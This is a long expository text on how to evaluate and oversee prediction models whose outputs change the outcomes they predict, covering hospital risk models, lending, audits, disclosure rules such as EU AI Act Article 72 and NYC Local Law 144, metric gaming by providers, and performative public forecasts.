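The main objection to a holdout is that it allows preventable harm. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that patients expect doctors to use all the information available, while a holdout withholds some of it for other people's benefit. Researchers usually justify randomisation in medical trials by equipoise, or real uncertainty about which option is better. An established model offers no such justification, because a hospital has reason to use it only if it helps, and in that case the held-out patients lose out.

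Chislett and colleagues reply that the alternatives also harm people. A model becomes less accurate if the provider never updates it, and one retrained on outcomes it has influenced can underestimate risk for the patients who most need treatment. Held-out patients also keep access to every treatment and to their doctors' judgement. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the retrained model could be less accurate for everyone.

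Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a holdout is acceptable depends on the model. They are open to one for SPARRA, which estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. General practitioners consider its scores among many other factors, so any harm from withholding them is likely to be small and slow to appear. They reject a holdout for the Epic Sepsis Model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes for patients in hospital, even if those patients consent.

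Their verdict on the sepsis model assumes that its alerts help. They accept that equipoise may exist when a hospital first deploys a model, before its benefit is established. The Epic model did poorly in the outside evaluation, so doctors could reasonably have doubted whether it helped. A randomised comparison at the start would have been easier to defend than a holdout from a proven system.

The objection is also weaker when treatment is scarce. If the hospital system could treat only 19,000 of its 20,000 flagged patients, choosing who gets treated by lottery would create a holdout without reducing the number of people treated, although some of the highest-risk patients would go untreated.

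### Accepting a few declined cases

In lending, the missing outcomes belong to declined applicants, so a lender can create the equivalent of a holdout by approving a few of them at random. The first bank in the earlier lending example declined 40,000 people, of whom 19% would have defaulted. If it lent to a random 1,000 of them, about 190 would default. The bank could then estimate the default rate among all applicants at 10%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. Without these loans, the worst-case bounds ran from 2.4% to 42.4%. The cost would be the losses on the 190 defaults, minus the interest from the 810 borrowers who repaid.

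*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German lender that gave some applicants small loans without scoring them. Of 59,593 applications, Kreditech accepted 39,579 and rejected 18,047. The remaining 1,967, or about 3%, appear to be the unscored group. A random sample of all applicants is a less efficient way to learn about declined ones, because many people in it, 60% in the worked example, would have received loans anyway.

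The sample stops being representative if some of the chosen applicants refuse the loan, or if the bank offers them smaller amounts to limit its losses. Similarly, a card company could let through a random share of the payments that its fraud model would block, but if it excluded large payments, it would learn nothing about fraud among them.

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit reports to follow declined applicants instead of relying on extra loans. More than 90% of the applicants in its data had at least one loan product on their report. This approach causes no additional defaults, but someone who keeps up with a car loan might still have defaulted on the loan that the bank refused.

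### Comparing hospitals and comparing years

A provider can also randomise whole hospitals, which is called a cluster trial. This suits an outside overseer, because hospitals may already publish their totals. The provider only has to disclose which hospitals have the model and confirm that it chose them at random.

A comparison between hospitals also includes side effects that a holdout within one hospital misses. In the earlier example of overstretched nurses, events among unflagged patients rose by a tenth. Held-out patients in the same hospital would be affected too, so their event rate would be 10.4%, compared with 7.4% for everyone else. This three-point difference overstates the benefit, because a hospital without the model would have a rate of 10%. Comparing hospitals gives the correct difference of 2.6 points.

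The disadvantage is that hospitals differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose each hospital has 5,000 patients, and event rates across hospitals have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Holding out one whole hospital, instead of 5,000 patients from across the system, would raise the standard error of the holdout's event rate from 0.4 to 1.1 points. With ten hospitals in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' event rates would be about 0.5 points, but ten hospitals would go without the model, which would result in about 1,500 preventable events. Patients' care would also depend on where they live, though Chislett and colleagues see some advantage in treating everyone in the same place alike.

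In a staggered introduction, or stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the model, but in random order. Chislett and colleagues mention one such trial in Welsh primary care, of a model that predicts emergency admissions. Suppose the hospital system divides its hospitals into two groups, while the base rate rises from 10% to 11% and then 12% for unrelated reasons:

| Period | Group A | Group B |
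|---|---|---|
| 1. Neither group has the model | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2. Only group A has it | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| 3. Both groups have it | 8.4% | 8.4% |

In the second period, group A has 30% fewer events than group B, which is the true effect of deployment. An analyst who pools all the periods has to adjust for time, because more hospitals use the model in later periods, when the base rate is higher. By the third period every hospital uses the model, so this design cannot show whether the model deteriorates later.

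An overseer who compared only the first and third periods would see a fall of 16%, about half the true effect. Such a before-and-after comparison is easy to make, but it counts every change as an effect of the model. It combines two kinds of shift that Fybish and Susnjak distinguish: exogenous shifts, such as an ageing population, and endogenous shifts, which the model causes.

The comparison can also exaggerate a model's benefit. If a hospital adopts a model after an unusually bad year, its event rate will probably fall the next year anyway, a pattern known as regression to the mean. Closer monitoring of flagged patients can have the opposite effect, by uncovering events that staff would previously have missed. Comparing AUCs instead does not solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that the AUC can rise when a deployment does harm. Figures for several earlier years would reveal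 a trend or an unusually bad year, but not the effect of another change that happened at the same time as deployment.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Patients with predicted risks of 19.9% and 20.1% are nearly identical, but a hospital with a 20% threshold treats only those above it. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the treatment is the likely cause. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design.

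Suppose 390 of 2,000 patients with predicted risks between 19% and 20% have an event, as do 205 of 2,000 patients with risks between 20% and 21%. Extending the trend from below the 20% threshold suggests that the higher-risk group would have had about 410 events without treatment. Treatment therefore prevents about half of those events, with a standard error of about four percentage points.

This design estimates the treatment effect without withholding treatment from anyone who would otherwise get it. Sensitivity can then be calculated from that estimate and separate event rates for flagged and unflagged patients. But the estimate applies only near the threshold, while the calculation needs the average effect among all flagged patients, which may differ. The comparison also fails if staff nudge some patients' scores over the threshold, or if another programme uses the same cut-off. An overseer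 would need event counts in narrow bands of predicted risk, which hospitals would have to publish specially.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied nearly a decade of data from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 6 to 9 to predict their risk of dropping out. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of their students twice a year, with each name labelled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. Students just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same predicted risk but different labels, so if the label helps, the two groups' graduation rates should differ.

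The study suggested weak or no effects, which could happen even if the predictions were accurate and helping students works. Liu and colleagues note that the state gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. Schools may have ignored the labels, or given similar help to students on both sides of a cut-off. The comparison also cannot detect benefits for students whose risk is far above the cut-off.

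Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts can predict dropout as reliably as data on individuals. In the 2025 version of their study, Perdomo and colleagues question how much individual predictions add where inequality drives outcomes, even if the predictions are accurate and effective help exists. An overseer can check how much a model adds by comparing it with a simple rule based on location. In the earlier two-district example, choosing patients by lottery within each district gave a sensitivity of 55%, only five points below the model's 60%.

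### Learning from logged predictions

A provider that has kept its old predictions may be able to estimate their effects without an experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when this is possible. The method trains a second model to predict the outcome from a person's features and the prediction that person received. The aim is to estimate what would happen if a person with the same features received a different prediction.

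Most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features. If students with poor attendance always receive a high-risk label, you cannot tell from their records whether the attendance or the label affected their graduation. The researchers prove that the effect of the prediction is not identified in general, but they give three conditions under which it is.

Randomness in a model's predictions can let an analyst estimate what would happen under a new model, provided that the old model had some chance of giving each person the same prediction as the new one. A provider might already add random noise to predictions, for example to protect privacy. Lenders cannot easily meet this condition because, as the researchers note, regulation makes it hard to assign interest rates at random.

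Another condition is that the prediction model is more complicated than the features' own effect on the outcome. Suppose a model predicts x² + x from a feature x, and the recorded outcomes follow 0.5x² + 0.8x. If the feature's own effect is linear, the x² term can only come from the prediction, so the outcome must be half the prediction plus 0.3x. But if the feature's own effect is 0.5x² + 0.8x, the same data would appear even if the prediction had no effect. The answer therefore depends on the analyst's assumption about the shape of the feature's effect, which the records can't be used to test. This method also assumes that the effects of the feature and the prediction are additive.

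The third condition is that predictions fall into separate categories, such as red and yellow labels, while the features' own effects on the outcome are smooth. The jump in outcomes at the cut-off between categories then measures the effect of the prediction, as in a regression discontinuity. This estimate applies only near the cut-off unless the effects of features and predictions are additive, in which case it applies to everyone.

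Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on Census income data with simulated effects. When none of the conditions held, forecasts for a new model were worse with the logged predictions than without them. With 200,000 cases, adding noise, using a more complex prediction model or rounding the predictions each solved the problem. With 5,000 cases, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a model gradually.

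Logging predictions should take little effort, but the method requires individual records. It also assumes that predictions do not change who appears in the data and that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome.

### Testing whether predictions have any effect

Sometimes an overseer first needs to know whether predictions change outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that replaces the model's predictions with random ones, so that each case has an equal chance of getting either prediction. The analyst then uses a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The model's own predictions would not work, because flagged and unflagged cases differ even if acting on a flag has no effect.

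If a share α₀ of one group has the event and a share α₁ of the other, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

In the running example, random flags would go to patients at every level of risk. If treatment halved events across all of them, from 10% to 5%, the formula gives about 210 patients per group, and a test of that size would still miss the effect about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl say that an effect falls in a "region of indistinguishability" when too few cases are available to detect it.

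They tried the test on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the data for men (p = 0.014) but not in the data for women (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and clicks were very rare. The test detected this effect in only 9% of repeated samples of 10,000 and in 52% of samples of 100,000.

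This case shows only that the test can detect the effects of a randomised action, because the position of an item on a page is a decision, not a prediction. The researchers also assume there is no effect in the women's data when they measure false alarms, but failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. Because the test compares averages, it would find nothing if a flag helped some patients and harmed as many others.

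Flagging patients by coin flip would be hard to justify in a hospital, because it would leave half of the highest-risk patients unflagged. A holdout allows a similar test with less risk to patients, by comparing its flagged patients with those the hospital treats.

A different test, the CheckerBoard detector from *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, looks for changes in who appears in the data. It assigns predictions by blocks of a chosen feature instead of using the model. A bank might approve applicants in some income brackets and decline those in others, then swap the two groups after every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, a bracket's share of applications should rise only while the bank is approving it. The detector compares the first and last 100 cases of each period, then tests for a difference across all the periods.

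In simulations of 100,000 cases, the detector was more reliable when effects were stronger and periods were longer. When the researchers added artificial effects to real data on water quality and loans, it almost always detected all but the weakest. It failed completely on credit-card data with only 0.17% of cases in the rarer class. Sudden outside changes also made detection much harder when they came more often than the swaps.

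False alarms occurred in up to 20% of simulations without any effect, far above the 1% significance level the researchers had set, though they consider the rate low. ADWIN, a conventional drift detector, detected weak effects better when paired with a simple prediction model, but it could not distinguish changes caused by the model from other changes.

The CheckerBoard detector also works poorly once a model has reshaped its population and the mix of cases has settled, because little change remains to detect. A provider should therefore run the test early. The test requires the provider to deliberately give some people the wrong prediction, which the researchers acknowledge may be infeasible or unethical.

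## What providers must disclose and how published figures can mislead

Most of the comparisons in the previous section depend on figures that providers rarely publish. A provider might disclose a single total, event rates by decision, a full table of predictions against outcomes, or individual records. Suppose the hospital system in the running example published a full table, and that its model estimates untreated risk correctly on average in each band:

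| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Recorded events | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 50,000 | 3% | 1,500 | 3% |
| 5–20% | 30,000 | 8.3% | 2,500 | 8.3% |
| 20–30% (treated) | 12,000 | 25% | 1,500 | 12.5% |
| Above 30% (treated) | 8,000 | 37.5% | 1,500 | 18.8% |

If the overseer knows that treatment halves events at every level of risk, each kind of disclosure leaves these possibilities:

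| Disclosure | Sensitivity | AUC of the risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Total events and total flags | 0–100% | 0–1 |
| The same, with event rates by decision | 60% | 0.51–0.94 |
| Table by risk band | 60% | 0.67–0.88 |
| Individual records | 60% | A single value |

An overseer can recover sensitivity from rates by decision alone, as an earlier section showed, and the risk bands add information about ranking. With individual records, the overseer can also check the provider's arithmetic and examine groups that the provider did not report.

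Even a full table contains only recorded outcomes. Patients with predicted risks above 20% had half as many events as the model predicted, and an overseer cannot tell from the table whether treatment prevented the rest or the model overstated their risk. Individual records would show the same pattern. In lending, no table has outcomes for declined applicants, however detailed it is.

### Simulated audits

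Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to see how access affects an auditor's conclusions. One set of audits examined a model that predicts reoffending within three years, using data on 25,835 people who left prison on parole in Georgia. The other examined a model that predicts whether someone has public health insurance, using data on 221,702 low-income New York residents. The auditor measured gaps between racial groups in how each model classified people, and the researchers compared each estimate with a baseline from the complete audit data.

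The auditor did well with only a table of predictions against outcomes for each group, even when the researchers added random noise to the counts. They added the noise under differential privacy, a method that limits what anyone can infer about a particular person. The estimates became unreliable only with very heavy noise or samples below about 5,000. In the running example, the heaviest noise at which the estimates stayed reliable would change an estimate of sensitivity by only about 0.2 percentage points.

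Individual records with the model's predictions allow more kinds of analysis, but small or incomplete samples caused serious errors. When the true gap was seven percentage points, the wrong group appeared to be disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. If the auditor had to run the model on records that lacked some of its inputs, estimates for the insurance data became unreliable when only two or three of the less important inputs were missing.

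Auditors without the model's predictions had to build a copy of the model from part of the data. They then needed about 160% more parole records to get reliable estimates. When 1% of the values of the most important inputs were missing for the disadvantaged group, 25% of their estimates fell within the baseline's margin of error, compared with 72% for auditors who had access to the model.

Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, gave the worst results. The researchers tried four ways of generating it, and all four understated the gaps between groups. PrivBayes, one of the four, made the groups look equal whether the true gap was small or large. An auditor would therefore learn less from synthetic records than from a simple table, even though a provider that offered the records would seem more open.

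These simulations assume that the auditor has the true outcome for every person, so they show how sampling and privacy measures affect an audit, but not how missing or altered outcomes do. Auditors can also use a table to answer only the questions its designers anticipated. Such tables can still be sufficient. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used them to investigate a model for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Zaccour and colleagues report that the institute's analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

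### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Article 72, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces in its original form, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers. The article does not specify that outcomes must be broken down by decision, and it does not require providers to publish their findings.

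The original Act would have standardised the monitoring plans. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a template and a list of what each plan must include (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then removed the harmonised plan from the Act, a change that a Council of the EU document presents as "offering more flexibility". The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

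The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* (Digital Policy Alert) nevertheless lists Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. It is unclear what this would mean in practice, because companies would be monitoring compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

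In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, as well as certain malfunctions. These reports cover outcomes but not how many patients the device assessed or flagged, so an overseer cannot calculate a rate from them. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release, but such guidance is not binding. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. It can impose conditions on individual devices, but neither document created a general duty to publish outcomes broken down by the device's decision.

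New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools audited independently every year and to post a summary of the audit online. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each racial and sex group that the tool selected, then divides each share by the highest share to get an impact ratio. A long-standing federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

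| Rule | Outcomes | Outcomes by decision | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Performance data, which may include outcomes | Not specified | No |
| FDA incident reports | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | No | Yes |
| Local Law 144 | No | No, only selections or scores by group | Summary only |

The New York audits do not cover how well the people hired later did their jobs, so they cannot show whether a tool predicts anything useful, even if it selects every group at the same rate.

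Published figures are also weak evidence of bias. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024, because the city kept no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

Some audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from that employer. Auditors can also use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

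Missing data is a more common problem. Of the audits in the study, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be from 27% to 60%, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

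For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the law bases the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers may use a very different cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's interview rate is 0.33 of men's.

### How figures improve when the model does not

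A provider can raise its model's precision by using a stricter threshold. If the hospital system treated only patients with predicted risks above 30%, the recorded event rate among flagged patients would rise from 15% to 18.8%, and precision on untreated outcomes would rise from 30% to 37.5%. But sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%, and the hospital system would have 1,500 more events. The stricter bank in the earlier lending example got its flattering default rate in much the same way.

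Changing the denominator can have a similar effect. If the hospital system started counting 20,000 healthy patients with a 1% risk, it would have 7,200 events among 120,000 patients. The published rate would fall from 7% to 6%, although no one's care had changed.

Providers can also choose easier cases. Suppose surgeons operate on 800 patients with a 2% risk of death and 200 with a 15% risk. They expect 46 deaths, a rate of 4.6%. If they turned away half of the high-risk patients, the rate would fall to 3.4%. But if those 100 patients had a 30% risk of death without surgery, total deaths would rise to 61.

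In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on deaths after coronary bypass surgery. The states adjusted the figures for how sick each surgeon's patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that the records omit. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere, before and after publication began. The researchers followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals cannot choose who has one.

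The report cards led to more bypass operations, but the additional surgery went to healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse outcomes, and the cost of care rose. Patients did end up at hospitals better suited to their needs, but the researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

A survey of Pennsylvania doctors supports the idea that surgeons avoided risky patients. In *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, Schneider and Epstein (1996) found that 63% of cardiac surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

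Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion about New York in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among elderly patients in New York, compared with 19% nationally. The share of New York patients who went to another state for surgery also fell, which would be unlikely if surgeons were turning many people away. But the death rates cover only patients who had surgery, so they would also fall if surgeons avoided the sickest. Dranove and colleagues' study is better evidence on this point because it includes patients who did not have surgery.

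Recording more risk factors can also improve a risk-adjusted figure, because it raises the expected number of deaths and so makes the same number of actual deaths look better. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled in two years. A provider whose own model supplies the expected number could get the same effect by predicting higher risks.

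### Two figures for content moderation

Online platforms often publish the share of removed items that their software found before any user reported them. Suppose users post 10,000 items that break the rules. Software finds 950 of them, and moderators remove another 50 after user reports. The platform can truthfully say that its software found 95% of the items it removed, although 9,000 remain online. If the platform made reporting harder, so that user reports led to only ten removals, the figure would rise to 99%.

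Prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, includes content the software missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates it every day. The company draws a random sample of items, and a language model decides whether each one breaks the rules. Items with more views or a higher predicted risk are more likely to be sampled, and the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight.

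Every item has some chance of selection, so the estimate does not depend on whether the risk scores are right. In Pinterest's simulations, making the scores much less accurate widened the margin of error by up to 63% but caused almost no bias. Using the scores raised the share of violations in the company's real samples by a factor of 6 to 11, so fewer items need to be sampled to measure rare violations.

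Labelling errors are a bigger problem. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the language model recognises 90% of violations but wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless content. Measured prevalence would be 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. If the company then eliminated the wrong labels, the published figure would fall to 0.09% without any change in what users saw. To correct for this, analysts can use a sample of human-checked labels to estimate r, the share of violations that the language model recognises, and f, the share of harmless content that it wrongly labels. Then

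true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

Prevalence, like the hospital's published event rate, measures what remains after the provider has acted. It can be low because the software works well or because few users post violating content. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, so an outside overseer cannot use them.

### Judging outcomes or inspecting the model first

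A regulator can act before seeing outcomes. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules on how a firm may train its model, on the trained model before deployment, and on outcomes after deployment. They see particular promise in inspecting the trained model, because an algorithm exists in full before anyone uses it, whereas a human decision-maker's policy is hard to examine in advance.

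They object to judging outcomes mainly because it can punish bad luck. The hospital system in the running example would publish a rate of 8.4% instead of 7% after a severe winter, even if the model and treatment worked as well as before.

They illustrate the choice with a lender that can use a risky or a conservative lending policy. The economy is equally likely to turn out good or bad. In a quarter of cases, the lender's training data reliably warn of a bad economy. Otherwise, there is a two-thirds chance of a good one. The lender always earns more from the risky policy, while the regulator wants it only if the economy is good. If an inspection costs the regulator c, the average payoffs are:

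| Approach | Lender's policy | Regulator's payoff | Lender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before deployment | Conservative only after a warning | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Conservative only after a warning | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious. Inspection gives the regulator a better result if it is cheap enough, and it costs less if done only after a bad outcome. The regulator then asks whether the lender's policy was reasonable given what the lender knew at the time.

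However, the example does not show that inspection is necessary. A milder penalty, which takes away the lender's profit after a bad outcome, would lead to the same lending policy without inspection. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the result depends on the details. If a good economy sometimes followed a warning, the lender might take the risk, because its losses are limited.

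Inspection is also difficult when a model is too complex for the regulator to understand. One response is to allow only simple models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that this usually sacrifices too much accuracy, and that regulators should instead examine the features of a complex model that are most relevant to their concern. They tested this on US credit records, using a model with more than 500 inputs. Without regulation, the lender would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a simple model reduced this gap by only one point and made predictions much worse. Auditing the inputs that best summarised the complex model reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and auditing those most related to group differences almost eliminated it.

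Neither kind of inspection shows what people will do with the predictions. At the hypothetical cancer centre, the model ranked patients well, but the treatment policy caused the harm. To find such harm before deployment, a regulator would have to examine the policy and evidence about its effects as well as the model.

### Rules that providers have an incentive to obey

Providers usually know more about their models than regulators do. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can design rules that lead providers of non-compliant models to stay out of the market while others choose to enter. In their scheme, a provider pays a licence fee and can then earn an amount, up to a cap, that depends on how its model performs on test cases.

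Suppose the rule requires accuracy above 75%. The provider's permitted earnings start equal to the fee, grow by 12.5% with each correct prediction and shrink by 37.5% with each wrong one. A model with 75% accuracy would break even on average. Ignoring the cap, a provider whose model is 85% accurate could expect to earn about 11 times the fee after 50 cases, while one whose model is 70% accurate could expect to recover only 28% of it. The provider of the 70% model therefore has no reason to apply, even though the regulator doesn't know the model's accuracy.

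Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two kinds of provider only if the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary and every random mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant. Many sensible rules don't meet the second condition. For example, a rule might require a model to be more than 75% accurate for each of two groups. A model that is 95% accurate for the first group and 65% for the second breaks this rule, as does a model with the opposite pattern. But a provider that chose between the two models with equal probability for each case would be 80% accurate for both groups and would pass.

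The paper treats this as a way of evading the rule without improving either model, though each group would get 80% accuracy on average. A regulator could reject all such mixtures, but that would also exclude honest providers with the same results. It could instead require an average accuracy above 75% across the groups, which meets the mathematical condition. But each of the original models would pass, despite being wrong about 35% of one group.

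The scheme also assumes that the provider cannot influence the outcomes used as evidence. If a hospital's licence required a precision above 20% on recorded outcomes, the model in the running example would fail with 15%, because treatment prevents some of the predicted events. If another hospital withdrew care from the same 20,000 flagged patients, and 12,000 had the event instead of the 6,000 expected without treatment, the model would pass with a recorded precision of 60%.

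## Forecasters that can influence the events they predict

In the examples so far, the organisation that used the predictions decided how to act on them. With a public forecast, such as an economic outlook or an election poll, readers decide how to react, and their reactions can change the event. This is why Morgenstern claimed, as mentioned earlier, that public economic forecasts defeat themselves.

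Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used a model of a commodity market to argue that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in the same year. All three looked for a fixed point, which is a forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the problem as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the resulting value and R describes how people react. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P.

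### When a public forecast can be correct

Suppose a health agency publishes a monthly forecast of the chance of a surge in infections. People who expect a surge meet fewer others, which makes a surge less likely. They might react in proportion to the forecast, so that the chance of a surge is 80% minus 0.6 times the forecast. Or they might all react when the forecast is above 50% and do nothing otherwise.

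| Published forecast | Chance of a surge, gradual reaction | Chance of a surge, sudden reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 65% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If people react gradually, a forecast of 50% is correct. If they react suddenly, every possible forecast is wrong.

A forecast can be correct despite influencing the event if the chance of the event changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. When the forecast is 0%, the actual chance cannot be lower, and when it is 100%, the actual chance cannot be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. A sudden jump can prevent this by taking the chance from above the forecast to below it.

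Even if a correct forecast exists, the agency may not be able to find it. If only half of the public believed the agency, so that the gradual reaction was half as strong, a forecast of 50% would lead to a 65% chance of a surge, and the correct forecast would be about 62%. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how much people will believe the forecast, as well as everything else that affects the outcome. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

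There can also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, from people who do the same, such as depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a bank run. In the second case, a forecast can be self-fulfilling.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance p of a bank run. After people have read the forecast, the actual chance is

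f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The newspaper could publish a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% and be correct, but the bank would be much safer with a forecast of 10%.

### Staying calibrated while shaping outcomes

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can stay calibrated without knowing how people react, even if they react suddenly. The forecaster learns from past outcomes and may have to randomize its forecasts.

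For example, the health agency could toss a coin each month to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%. With the sudden reaction, a surge would follow 80% of the forecasts of 49% and 20% of the forecasts of 51%, or 50% overall. An overseer who rounded forecasts to the nearest five percentage points would record them all as 50%, see a surge in half of those months, and consider the agency perfectly calibrated.

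One algorithm that Perdomo uses searches past forecasts and their errors for a level near which the forecasts were too low about as much as they were too high. If all past forecasts were too low, it forecasts 100%, and if all were too high, it forecasts 0%. In the agency's case, forecasts below 50% would be too low and forecasts above 50% would be too high, so the algorithm would settle around 50%.

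After n rounds, the forecaster has n rules for turning a person's characteristics into a forecast, and it picks one at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The guarantee can cover many subgroups at once, such as age groups or districts. It assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not people's characteristics, and that people keep reacting to forecasts in the same way.

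Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can be almost useless. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time and give an error of only 0.01. Always forecasting 100% would give the same error, but the event would happen 99% of the time.

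An overseer who checks only calibration therefore cannot tell whether a forecaster has influenced events, or whether its influence was good. The outcomes look the same as they would if the forecaster had no influence and its probabilities were correct. In the bank example, one newspaper could always forecast a 10% chance of a run and another 90%. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but the second newspaper's readers would cause a run nine times out of ten.

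### Why accuracy scores can reward influence

Overseers can also judge forecasters with a scoring rule, which scores each forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21, while forecasts of 10% and 50% both have an expected squared error of 0.25.

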